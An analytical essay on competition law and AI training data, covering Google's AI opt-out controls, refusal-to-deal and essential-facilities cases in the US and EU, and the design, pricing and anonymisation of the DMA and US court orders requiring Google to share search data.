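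In June, Google began testing a switch in Search Console, its tool for site owners, that lets sites opt out of AI features in Search. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says sites that opt out receive no traffic from those features and that the choice doesn't affect their ordinary ranking. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that the switch covers a whole site and that sites are included by default. The switch doesn't apply to the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google's *Google will let websites opt-out of AI Mode & Overviews in Search*, so publishers still need Google-Extended to opt out there.

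By July the switch had appeared for some sites in the United States and elsewhere, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026). Page-level controls will take longer; Google told the CMA it needed nine months to build them. Google has until December 2026 to start reporting clicks, and its first reports did not include them, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*.

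These rules could help a newcomer even though they give rival developers no data. In the free-entry example, a newcomer that alone lacks an archive earns 16. If its three rivals lose the archive too, all four earn 100, which just covers the newcomer's training cost, but users get worse products. The effect will be small if most publishers keep the default setting, and a site that relies on readers from AI Overviews has good reason to keep it. A critic writing in The Sling, a competition policy journal, objects that the rules only govern how Google takes content and don't stop Google from taking it.

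The controls may also lead Google to pay more publishers. PYMNTS mentions a pilot in which Google pays about 100 publishers for content used in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. If such payments become normal, Google and its rivals would face more equal terms.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its investigation of Google in December 2025, under the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position. It covers YouTube's terms on AI training and the use of publishers' pages in AI answers. According to The Sling, publishers had already complained to the EU and British authorities that Google forces them to accept Gemini training on their content to be visible on the web.

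The YouTube part bears more directly on concentration. If Google had to pay creators or let them opt out, its costs would rise, but rivals would still lack the videos. If Google also had to drop its ban on rivals training on the videos, rivals could license footage that creators had already uploaded. The Commission has no legal deadline and has yet to announce a decision. Its orders on sharing search data are separate and come under the Digital Markets Act. The legal test for making a dominant company supply its rivals is stricter than the test for finding that it treated publishers unfairly.

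### Buying a data supplier

A developer that lacks a source of data can buy one. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which recruited and managed people to label data and write training examples for many leading developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Because Meta bought non-voting shares, US law did not require it to notify the antitrust agencies in advance. The purchase did not change the HHI for frontier models because Scale did not sell any.

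Scale's other customers worried that Meta would learn what they were working on. Reuters reported within days that Google, the largest of them, planned to leave. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. OpenAI, which had already been using Scale less, stopped working with it. The work went to competitors such as Surge AI, Turing and Mercor, and in July Scale cut about 14 per cent of its staff.

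Meta gained a supplier without depriving its rivals of one, because the people who write training examples can work for any company and new intermediaries can recruit them within weeks. Such a purchase would threaten the entry of new developers only if one buyer controlled most of the intermediaries or signed the experts to exclusive contracts.

SpaceX's purchase of the coding tool Cursor is more likely to give its owner data that others cannot get. SpaceX also owns SpacexAI, which already trains Grok on anonymised workflow data from Cursor. Only Cursor records this data, so rivals cannot get it by hiring Cursor's staff. OpenAI and Anthropic can collect similar data through their own coding tools, Codex and Claude Code. A newcomer without such a tool might have bought the data from Cursor while it was independent. SpaceX's advantage will last only as long as programmers keep using Cursor,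 and those who prefer a rival's models can switch to another tool.

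## Testing whether a refusal to share data breaks competition law

A developer that cannot buy a platform's data, collect similar data or buy the company that holds it can still ask a court to order access. It is unlikely to succeed, because in both the United States and the EU even a dominant company may normally choose its own customers. The U.S. Department of Justice traces the American rule to the Supreme Court's 1919 *Colgate* decision. Courts have made a few exceptions for inputs that rivals cannot do without, and a request for training data must fit one of them.

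### The American test

In the early 1970s MCI, a young telephone company, sold private long-distance lines to businesses. Some of its services could reach customers only through AT&T's local networks, and AT&T refused to connect them. In the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), a federal appeals court upheld a jury's finding that this refusal was illegal. It listed four things a rival must prove:

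1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

AT&T completely controlled the local networks. MCI could not have afforded to lay millions of miles of cable to homes and offices, and regulators would not have allowed it. AT&T admitted refusing the connections and showed no legitimate technical or business reason. Its managers had written of "buying time" through "delaying tactics".

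The court drew these elements partly from two Supreme Court decisions. In *Terminal Railroad* (1912), a group of railways controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis, and the Supreme Court required them to admit other railways on equal terms. In *Otter Tail* (1973), a power company refused to sell wholesale electricity to towns that wanted to run their own local supply, or to carry electricity to them from other suppliers. The Supreme Court held that the company was illegally using its control of transmission to protect its retail monopoly.

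In a third decision, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains. That company had ended a joint ticket that it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth. The smaller company then in effect offered to buy its rival's tickets at full retail price, but the larger one still refused to sell them.

### How *Trinko* narrowed it

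In *Verizon v. Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2004) made antitrust claims over a refusal to share much harder to win. A 1996 law required Verizon to share parts of its local telephone network with competitors, but it left many of their orders unfilled. Regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A New York law firm that was a customer of one competitor then sued Verizon under antitrust law and lost.

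The Court distrusted forced sharing because it can reduce the monopolist's incentive to build a facility and the rival's need to build its own. Judges would also have to set the price, quantity and other terms, which the Court thought they were badly suited to do. It added that competitors who have to negotiate with each other may start to collude.

In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court read the earlier cases narrowly. The company in *Aspen Skiing* had given up a profitable arrangement and refused to sell to its rival even at full retail price, which suggested it was accepting a loss to weaken that rival. Verizon had never chosen to deal with its rivals, so the Court could not infer its motives from its reluctance to sell to them at a regulated price. Otter Tail already sold the same service to other customers, whereas Verizon had to design new systems to let rivals in. The railways in *Terminal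 Railroad* had acted together, so judges could order equal admission without working out a price.

In *Trinko*, the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It said it had never recognised an essential-facilities doctrine and saw no need to adopt or reject one, and added that the doctrine has no purpose where rivals already have access. Because the Court did not reject the doctrine, lower courts can still apply the four elements from *MCI*, but a plaintiff must now also explain why its case resembles *Aspen Skiing* more than *Trinko*. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), a law review article, criticises the ruling for deferring to monopolists on the theory that the pursuit of monopoly profits drives innovation.

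### The European test

European law developed its own version of this test through four cases, three of which concerned information. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and the UK each published their own weekly television listings and refused to license them to a company that wanted to print a combined weekly guide. None of them offered such a guide, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found the refusal abusive.

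*Bronner* (1998) set the general standard. The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. It lost because it could sell its paper by post and in shops, even if those methods worked less well. The Court added that the publisher would have had to show that a second network would not be economically viable even for newspapers with a circulation comparable to its rival's, not just that it was too small to build its own.

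*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a data company that divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting sales of medicines. Its customers had come to depend on the map, and a competitor wanted to use it. The Court held that a competitor seeking access to intellectual property must intend to offer something new rather than essentially duplicate what the owner already sells. It also held that a refusal can break competition law even if the owner has never sold the input, as long as there is potential demand for it.

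In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's lower court upheld an order requiring Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to make their servers work with Windows. The court did not think that rivals' small remaining presence in a few niches amounted to effective competition. It also accepted that a refusal can harm technical development even when nobody can name a specific new product that it prevents.

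The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) bring these rulings together and expressly include data among the inputs they cover. Where a dominant company has developed an input solely for its own use, a competitor can normally obtain it only if all of the following are true:

- The input is indispensable, so that the competitor can't realistically duplicate it, get an equivalent elsewhere, or enter or stay viably in the market without it.
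- The refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that competitor.
- The refusal limits technical development, for example by preventing a new product (for intellectual property only).
- The dominant company has no objective justification.

A substitute for the data normally defeats the claim, even if it is less advantageous. The guidelines show which cases the Commission is likely to bring, though they don't bind the courts.

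### When the *Android Auto* exception applies

In 2018 the Italian energy group Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging points for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. Google later told Euronews (2025) that the feature was relevant to only 0.04 per cent of cars in Italy when Enel asked for it.

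JuicePass could clearly operate without Android Auto, so Enel would probably have lost under *Bronner*. But the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that Enel did not have to show that access was indispensable. This exception applies when a dominant company developed its platform to let other businesses use it, and not solely for its own business, and when access would make the applicant's product more attractive to consumers. The refusal must also be capable of hindering competition, though the applicant's market position need not have weakened. The company may refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must provide access within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate fee.

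If a company has already let other companies onto its platform, that helps to show that it built the platform for them. When the case returned to Italy's highest administrative court, Google argued that Android Auto was a closed system. According to *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, an academic analysis of the case, the court rejected this argument partly because Google had admitted another company's app, and it upheld the competition authority's decision.

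Whether the exception covers data is unsettled. The Court of Justice wrote about a digital platform, but the European Commission applies the same rule to any input that a dominant company develops for others to use, and its definition of inputs includes data. *A Landmark Judgment* argues against extending the exception beyond platforms and illustrates the danger with *Magill*. The broadcasters in that case had licensed their listings to newspapers free of charge, so they had arguably created the listings for others to use. Under a wider exception, Magill would not have had to prove that it needed them.

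The same reasoning would apply to a platform that licenses its archive to some AI developers and refuses others. In the United States, too, a company that has sold its data and then stops is easier to sue than one that never sold any. Both legal systems therefore give a cautious platform a reason not to start licensing, even though new AI developers need platforms to license their data.

### Data cases so far

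hiQ Labs copied public profiles from LinkedIn to tell employers, among other things, which of their staff were likely to leave. In 2017 LinkedIn sent it letters demanding that it stop, and briefly blocked its access. hiQ sued on several antitrust theories, including refusal to deal and denial of an essential facility. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all the antitrust claims in September 2020.

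hiQ failed first on market definition. It had described a market for "people analytics" that in effect contained only products using LinkedIn's data. But the judge pointed out that employers could analyse their own performance reviews and CVs, and that competitors could gather public information from Google, Facebook and industry directories. hiQ replied that these sources were of lower quality, but it had not shown that the difference was large enough to create a separate market.

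The refusal-to-deal claim failed under a reading of *Aspen Skiing* used by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. A plaintiff there must show that the defendant ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing, that the defendant's only conceivable purpose was to profit later from excluding competitors, and that the defendant already sells the product to similar customers. LinkedIn had sent staff to hiQ's conferences and knew what hiQ was doing, but the judge did not count this as a course of dealing. He allowed hiQ to rewrite its antitrust claims, and hiQ declined, according to a later court filing by LinkedIn (2020).

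Thomson Reuters refused to license its legal content to Ross Intelligence, a direct competitor, as Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) recounts, but the antitrust claim that reached the evidence stage in their dispute was about tying. Ross alleged that Thomson Reuters forced customers who wanted Westlaw's database of court decisions to take its search tools as well. LawNext's *In Westlaw ROSS Litigation, Judge Allows ROSS's Antitrust Case to Move Forward* (2022) reports that this claim survived an early challenge, while a claim that Thomson Reuters had brought a sham lawsuit did not.

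In September 2024 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the tying claim too. Ross had to show that enough customers wanted the database and the search tools separately, and its best evidence of demand for the database alone was an email from one law firm. Ross argued that Thomson Reuters used to sell court decisions in books with no search tool, but Bibas answered that books have indexes and tables of contents. Ross's expert also defined the two markets in only nine short paragraphs, with no economic modelling. Bibas did not have to decide whether Thomson Reuters should have licensed its content.

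These outcomes are typical. *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn Corp., the Web Scraping Saga Continues*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that antitrust arguments had had any success in only one American web-scraping case before *hiQ*, and that an appeals court overturned that decision. In Europe, JD Supra's *Antitrust Authorities Target Both Exploitative And Exclusionary Abuses Of Dominance* describes the Commission's current investigation of Google as part of a shift towards cases about unfair treatment of suppliers and customers. The investigation could therefore end in better terms for publishers without a ruling on what Google owes to rival developers.

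### Three requests by an AI developer

Suppose a frontier developer asks for YouTube's videos, Reddit's archive and the copy of the web that Google makes for its search engine. The table gives the likely answer to each part of the American and European tests.

| Element | YouTube videos | Reddit's archive | Google's web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: a monopolist controls it | Plausible for online video, unproven for training footage | Doubtful | Yes for search, unproven for training text |
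| US: rivals can't duplicate it | Partly true | Partly true | False for most pages |
| US: the owner denies it to a competitor | Yes | No | Yes for the full crawl |
| US: the owner could supply it | Where creators agree | Yes | Where publishers agree |
| US: the owner ended a profitable arrangement | No | No | No |
| EU: the owner developed it for others to use | Arguable | Arguable, since Reddit sells licences | Probably not |
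| EU: the developer can't compete without it | Probably false | False | False |
| Likely result | Fails in the US, arguable in the EU | Fails in both | Fails in both |

The YouTube request is the strongest. Even a company as large as Google would struggle to build a comparable collection, because creators have been uploading videos since 2005 and many of those videos exist nowhere else. A developer can buy footage from creators, but that would cover only a small part of what YouTube holds.

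In an American court the request would probably fail because Google has never sold the videos for training, so it has not ended an arrangement like the one in *Aspen Skiing*. The developer could cite *Otter Tail* and argue that Google already delivers the same videos to the public. But viewers may only watch them, and a licence to copy them for training would be a new product, like the network parts in *Trinko*.

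Much of the rest would depend on how the market is defined. If the market is general-purpose models, OpenAI and Anthropic already compete in it without a licence from YouTube, although OpenAI is a less convincing example because it reportedly used YouTube transcripts. If the market is models that generate video, footage matters far more, and a court might find that it has no adequate substitute. A developer could therefore win access for a video product without proving that the data is necessary to compete at the frontier.

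In Europe the developer would try to rely on *Android Auto* to avoid having to prove indispensability. It would point out that Google built YouTube for creators and viewers to use, and lets creators permit training by third parties. Google would answer that it opened the site for uploading and watching videos, not for training models. Even a successful claim would probably cover only the videos of creators who have agreed to training, since Google cannot license their rights for them.

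A claim for access to Reddit's archive fails for almost the opposite reasons. Reddit already sells the data, so it could easily supply it, but the denial of access that American law requires would be hard to show. Reddit also doesn't train a frontier model, so a refusal wouldn't protect any business of its own in that market. A developer that finds the price too high is objecting to the terms of access, which American courts are especially reluctant to set.

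European law is more open to complaints about terms, and Reddit's licensing business might bring it within the *Android Auto* exception. But the developer would first have to show that Reddit is dominant. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) notes that the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below a 40 per cent market share. Reddit would probably reach 40 per cent only in a market as narrow as English-language discussion threads. A court that included other forums, social networks and question-and-answer sites in the market would reject the claim because Reddit would not be dominant.

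Judge Mehta's finding that Google is a monopolist in search supports the request for Google's crawl. The request is weaker on whether rivals can duplicate the crawl, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl all copy the web themselves, and under *Bronner* it doesn't matter that their copies are less complete.

The developer could limit its request to pages that publishers open to Google and close to everyone else. Rivals need these pages most because they cannot duplicate them. But Google is less free to share them than the rest of its crawl, because doing so would override the publishers' choice to shut others out. Even if Google handed them over, the developer would still need a copyright licence or a legal exception to train on them.

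A developer might have a better chance with a more modest request, such as asking for the search results Google already makes available to some AI companies so that it can ground its chatbot's answers. It could argue, as in *Otter Tail*, that Google already sells this service to others. Access would help the developer keep its product up to date, but would not give it a training set.

### Whether data should count as an essential facility

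The argument for sharing is in one respect stronger for data than for the facilities in the older cases. The Seventh Circuit noted that limited space in a terminal or warehouse can justify a refusal, but data is nonrival, so a dataset cannot fill up. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, the law professors Stucke and Ezrachi add that control of data can reinforce itself through the feedback loop between usage and quality. They say many competition officials have admitted to them that their agencies missed or underrated such dynamics while today's largest platforms were growing. They consider it far easier to keep a market open than to reopen it.

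Essential-facilities law makes it hard to act early against a refusal to share data, because a plaintiff has to prove that a company already dominates a market and that nobody can replace its data. By the time the evidence is strong enough, the newcomers who needed the data may have gone out of business.

Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, doubt that data does much to protect incumbents. They found few empirical studies of self-reinforcing data advantages, and pointed out that OpenAI and the image-generation company Midjourney had overtaken platforms with far more data. That example is weaker now, because Google held the top three places in the Arena ranking in November 2026. But Google also has vast computing power, so its recovery can't be attributed to data with any confidence.

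Manne and Auer also object to calling data a barrier. They argue that when a company uses data to improve its product, this amounts to calling competition itself a barrier. The argument is persuasive for feedback that a company earns by attracting users, but less so for data that a company keeps from others by contract, such as YouTube's videos, because the contract doesn't improve the product.

The free-entry example can show that the incentive objection from *Trinko* depends on the price of access. Suppose a dataset costs 150 to collect, and a model trained without it is worth 10 less to users.

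| Rule | Does anyone collect the data? | Firms | Total sales | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collector keeps the data | Yes | 3 | 40 | 3,750 |
| The collector must share it free | No | 4 | 40 | 2,500 |
| All users of the data split its cost | Yes | 4 | 48 | 2,500 |

A developer that keeps the data earns 300 after training costs, so spending 150 to collect it is worthwhile. If it must share the data free, enough rivals enter to remove its profit and it cannot recover the 150, so nobody collects the data. If four developers split the cost, each pays 37.5 and still has 6.5 left after training, and users are better off than under either of the other rules. The objection that forced sharing discourages data collection is therefore strong against free access but much weaker against access at a price that covers the cost of collection.

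The case for making a company share its data also depends on why it collected the data. YouTube and Reddit gathered their material to sell advertising, and would probably keep gathering it if they had to share it. A developer that pays experts to write problems or build training environments uses the results only to train its models, and might stop commissioning them if it had to share them. The case for sharing is therefore weakest for the kinds of data on which frontier developers now spend heavily.

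Setting the right price would be hard. Plausible prices for the 80 billion tokens that publishers withheld from Google's AI training differ by a factor of more than 20. A judge would have to pick a figure within that range, guided by a few licences whose terms are often secret.

Sharing also spreads personal data. If ten developers hold copies of someone's conversations, a request to delete them has to reach all ten. This is a serious objection to sharing chat logs and a weaker one to sharing pages that anyone can read, though a dominant company has an interest in raising it in both cases. The case for sharing general web text is weaker because developers can use other text instead, and models trained without opted-out pages lose little general ability.

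### A right that only rich rivals can use

Opponents of forced sharing usually worry about its effect on investment. They pay less attention to the possibility that a sharing order would help only the companies just behind the leader.

In the first row of the table, one of three developers keeps a dataset to itself. Suppose a court orders it to share, and each recipient has to spend 50 on fees, lawyers and engineers to use the data. Both rivals accept, because each rival's earnings from sales rise from 100 to 225. The three developers then have equal shares, and the HHI falls from 3,750 to 3,333. A fourth developer with the data would earn 144 from sales, less than the 150 it would need for training and the data together, so it stays out. It would enter only if using the data cost less than 44.

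The order can even make entry harder for a company that cannot afford the data. Before the order, two of the three established developers also lacked the data, and a newcomer without it would have earned 64 from sales. Once all three have it, that newcomer would earn only 16. If it could train for 60, it could have survived before the order, but now it has to raise another 50.

These cases can also take years. MCI sought an injunction in 1973 and was still arguing its case in the appeals court ten years later. Enel launched JuicePass in 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. Ross had been closed for three years when Judge Bibas rejected its antitrust claim. A developer with billions of dollars can keep training new models while it waits for a judgment, but a start-up that needs the data for its first model may run out of money before the trial.

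## Designing a duty to share data

A newcomer doesn't need to win a refusal-to-deal case if a legislature has already imposed a duty to share, or if a court orders sharing to remedy an earlier violation. Google faces one order of each kind for its search data. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to share search data with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission set out in detail how Google must do this. In the United States, Judge Mehta ordered sharing as part of the remedy for Google's search monopoly, and issued his final judgment on 5 December 2025.

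### Why Google's first programme attracted one customer

The EU duty has applied since March 2024. Google at first designed its own method of complying, which released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. According to PPC Land, which has examined most of the Commission's full decision, this rule and a second threshold for results removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries, but only 30 to 40 per cent of all searches.

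A small example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose 100 people type "weather" and 50 other people each type a query that nobody else types. A filter that drops the 50 rare queries removes a third of the searches but 98 per cent of the unique queries (50 out of 51). Over 13 months, between 80 and 90 per cent of queries come from only one user. Small search engines need the rare queries most, because they already see the common ones.

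The data also located users only by country, and because Google released it once a quarter, it was on average four and a half months old. A company with less than €500 million in European search revenue would have paid about €3.3 million for each quarter's full dataset. Google also excluded AI chatbots. By July 2026 the programme had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample.

### Who qualifies

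Under the July decision, any company that offers a search engine in the EU can apply, and a chatbot that searches the web counts as one. Google had argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, but the Commission replied that a chatbot's search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages as a traditional search engine does.

Under the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an applicant must have offered search in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have received more than €50 million in capital investment. Either way, it must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. Google can reject companies under EU sanctions and companies controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk. Recipients must process the data in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and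 Norway) or guarantee equivalent protection elsewhere.

The American criteria rely more on judgement. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) requires a "qualified competitor" to meet data security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to US national security. The competitor must also show that it plans to invest and compete in, or with, the markets for general search or search advertising. AI products count if one of their main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics. Judge Mehta named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no trouble requalifying each year.

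The two systems also differ in who decides which competitors get Google's data. In the United States, the federal and state governments that sued Google decide, after consulting a technical committee. In the EU, Google reviews applications against the Commission's criteria, which gives it the first say.

### Which data recipients get

The European order covers data on what users searched for, what they saw, how Google ranked it and what they clicked. Each record would contain the words the user typed, any correction Google made, and the user's language, type of device and approximate location. It would also list the addresses of the results, their positions on the page, and the order and approximate length of the user's visits to them. If most people who click the first result come straight back and then stay on the fourth, a rival can learn that the fourth result answers the query better.

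Google must share whatever data it collects to improve its own search engine, except where anonymisation or technical limits prevent this. It does not have to share its algorithms. The order covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, though recipients get only the first query of each AI Mode session. The Commission has left data from the Gemini app for later talks. Recipients will see that an advertisement appeared and whether users clicked it, but not the address it led to.

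The data will arrive in daily batches, at least seven days after each search. Google needs some of that time to process and anonymise the records. The delay also makes the data less useful for copying Google's current results, so recipients have more reason to develop their own technology.

American recipients get two kinds of data. The index data is a catalogue of the web pages Google has found, with their addresses. The user-side data comes from records of searches and clicks, including those used by Glue, one of Google's ranking systems. Judge Mehta justified sharing both by citing what he called the "scale gap". Google's exclusive deals with companies such as Apple let it see far more queries than its rivals, and it used those queries to improve its results. He refused to order Google to share advertising data because the government had not shown how this would increase competition.

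Google must also syndicate search results, supplying them to competitors to show to their own users. Neither order gives recipients the text of the web pages. The judge declined to make Google let publishers opt out of having their pages used in its AI products, so publishers' complaints about that use must be settled elsewhere.

### How Google must anonymise the data

The European decision requires Google to remove account names, IP addresses and exact times. It also replaces the requirement that 30 people had typed the whole query, which had emptied the earlier dataset. Under the new test, software splits each query into names, addresses, numbers and single words, and checks whether more than 50 signed-in users included each part in their searches over 13 months. "Bus from dundrum to red cow" could pass even if only one person ever typed it, because many people use each of the words. The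 new threshold removes between 10 and 20 per cent of unique queries, and a separate rule removes unusually long ones.

Google must also put each user in a group of at least 1,000 people who searched that day in the same language, from the same area and on the same type of device. The areas are EU statistical regions, most with 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants. If a group is too small, Google reports only the country, and if the country group is also too small, Google deletes the record. The Commission expects 95 per cent of users to be in groups of at least 29,000. Recipients may see at most three related queries linked to the same person.

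The group of 1,000 protects users' location, language and device, but it doesn't require 1,000 people to have typed the same words. The new dataset can therefore keep rare queries that Google's own method deleted, which is why Google says the dataset is unsafe.

### What recipients may do with the data

Recipients of the European data may use it only to develop and improve search services. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models, build advertising profiles or systematically replicate Google's results. The training ban also prevents chatbot developers from using the data to train the language models underlying their chatbots.

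A chatbot developer may still use the data to improve the searches its chatbot uses to ground answers in current pages. It can learn which spelling corrections people accept and which pages satisfied earlier users, and find popular pages that its own crawler has missed. It may also train specialised models for these tasks, as long as it first checks that they don't reproduce records in a way that could identify users.

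The Commission thinks this could matter a great deal. According to PPC Land, the Commission believes Google's chatbots already find web content better than ChatGPT, Claude or Mistral's Vibe because of what Google has learned from its search data.

The ban on training may be hard to enforce in some cases. A developer that uses the data to find pages it is missing may crawl them for its search index, and would then have text it could also use for pretraining. Using the dataset to choose training text would probably break the rules, but an auditor would struggle to show why a particular page was in a training set. A developer that already crawls widely would gain little from cheating this way.

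In the American case, Google proposed a licence that would let recipients use the data only to serve users in the United States, through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product, and would bar them from selling or sharing it. Judge Mehta agreed that there should be a licence but changed Google's terms to meet some of the government's objections. His judgment also limits training on syndicated results.

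### What the data costs

Google wanted to charge according to the value of the data, but nobody sells anything quite like it. Google's highest estimate of what it could charge in total was $20 billion to $25 billion. The Commission instead based the price on cost. Google may recover the extra cost of preparing, storing and delivering the data, plus a return on the capital this requires, capped at the average return that its investors and lenders expect. It normally can't charge for collecting the data, which it does anyway to run its search engine. It may add a margin for recipients large enough to meet the gatekeeper thresholds, but never for small and medium-sized companies.

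Each recipient pays its own costs and an equal share of the costs that all recipients cause together:

total charge = own costs + one-off common costs / *n*₀ + yearly common costs / *n*, added up over the years

Here *n*₀ is the number of recipients when access opens and *n* is the number in a given year. Google's actual costs are not public. Suppose building the system costs €20 million, running it costs €6 million a year, and each recipient adds €2 million in costs of its own over five years. The common costs then total €50 million over the five years.

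| Recipients throughout | Share of common costs | Total over five years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €5 million | €7 million | €1.4 million |
| 4 | €12.5 million | €14.5 million | €2.9 million |
| 2 | €25 million | €27 million | €5.4 million |
| 1 | €50 million | €52 million | €10.4 million |

A start-up with €50 million in capital would spend 29 per cent of it on the data if there were four recipients, and 14 per cent if there were ten. A high price could therefore push the price up further, because each company that turns down the data leaves the others with a larger share of the running costs.

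The price of the data depends heavily on how many companies apply early. The Commission sets *n*₀ by counting the companies that have started an audit or qualified within six months of the decision, and later recipients pay the same one-off share. If only two companies are ready in time and eight more join soon afterwards, each latecomer in the example pays about €15 million over five years instead of €7 million. Companies that wait to see whether Google's appeal succeeds could therefore make the data more expensive for everyone, including themselves.

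In the United States, recipients pay Google's marginal cost of supplying the data to them. If that excludes the cost of building the system, the rule would favour small companies, but Google would have to bear the building cost itself.

### How long access lasts and who supervises it

Each European recipient chooses how long to receive the data, up to five years, and must delete each record after 13 months. Google must keep offering the data to new recipients for as long as its search engine remains designated under the Digital Markets Act. The American remedies last six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

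Five years may be enough to build a good ranking system, but a company that still has few users by then would lose access to data on new searches and return to the disadvantage that sharing was meant to reduce. A longer limit would help such a company but give it less reason to become independent of Google. The Commission can revisit the limit if five years proves too short.

Before a European recipient gets the full dataset, an independent auditor must confirm that it has credible plans to improve its own search engine and adequate protection for the data. The recipient must keep the data in an isolated system where staff can't combine it with other records. A second audit follows within six months, then one every year. The Commission can order more audits if it suspects a breach, and will review the arrangement within two years.

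Judge Mehta also thought that audits alone would be too slow, because they find misuse only after it has happened. He therefore requires qualified competitors to show every year that they still meet the criteria. The government objected that this was unnecessary red tape for a company like Microsoft, but the judge expected the burden to be small.

### Where the appeals stand

Google challenged the European order at the EU's General Court in late September 2026. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that the company also asked the court to suspend the order while it hears the case. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google must keep to the timetable unless the court grants that request. It had to finish the dataset by November and must announce final prices by January 2027.

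The American remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but competitors had received no data by May. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) explains that the five-member technical committee had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the detailed criteria for qualifying. In the autumn Google and the government were still arguing over implementation. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the government's proposals went beyond the judge's order.

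Google is appealing both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies. The federal and state governments have cross-appealed, asking for the trial court to consider harsher remedies, as MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026) reports. The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October. If Google gets the finding overturned, its US duty to share data ends too. The European duty would survive because it doesn't depend on proof of an antitrust violation.

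### Whether the anonymisation is good enough

Google's main public objection to the European order is that it would expose private searches. In a statement quoted in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026), the company says it would have to share people's search history "without sufficient anonymization". In April, it told journalists that its security team had linked individual queries to named users in less than two hours under the draft rules.

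The Commission disputes how much this test proved. Google's work took at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, who faced none of the security controls that recipients must use. They picked unusual queries instead of targeting a chosen person or identifying users in large numbers. The draft also required groups of only 50 people, while the final decision requires 1,000.

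The Commission's experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person. In a group of 1,000 queries, they succeeded as little as 10 per cent of the time for queries on similar topics, and did little better than chance for unrelated ones. Unrelated searches matter most for privacy, because together they can form a profile of someone's life. In 2006 journalists identified users by combining their searches in logs released by the internet company AOL. Google found a mistake in the experts' report, which gave a success rate of 20 per cent for very similar queries in a group of 5,000 when the correct figure was about 50 per cent.

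The Wolters Kluwer legal commentary *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* calls the final rules a clear improvement but notes that a query made up only of common words can still be unique. The evidence therefore supports the Commission's position on the risk of mass identification, but it also supports Google's narrower point that some queries could still identify the people who typed them.

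The legal dispute is about what counts as anonymous. Google argues that it must make identification practically impossible before the data leaves its systems, so a contract with the recipient can't make up for weak anonymisation. The Commission treats contracts and audits as part of the protection. It also requires Google to anonymise only the people who search, not the people they search for. Google's interpretation would again require removing much of the useful data.

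More recipients also mean more places from which the data could leak. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in any year, the chance of at least one over five years would be about 10 per cent with two recipients and 39 per cent with ten. These figures are illustrative, but they show that adding recipients to make the data cheaper also makes it harder to protect.

### Google's incentive to delay

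A patent holder that licenses its technology usually wants more licensees, because they pay it. The Wolters Kluwer commentary points out that Google has the opposite incentive. At a price close to cost, Google earns almost nothing from sharing and strengthens its competitors, so it gains by supplying the data late or making it less useful. The order doesn't give recipients temporary access during price disputes or require an independent auditor to check Google's costs.

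Google's record gives some support to this worry. In March 2025 the Commission asked for a week of Irish search data to test Google's anonymisation. The Commission got access in July, found inconsistencies and received a corrected dataset in September. Google replies that the work is difficult, and that building the anonymisation alone takes three to four months.

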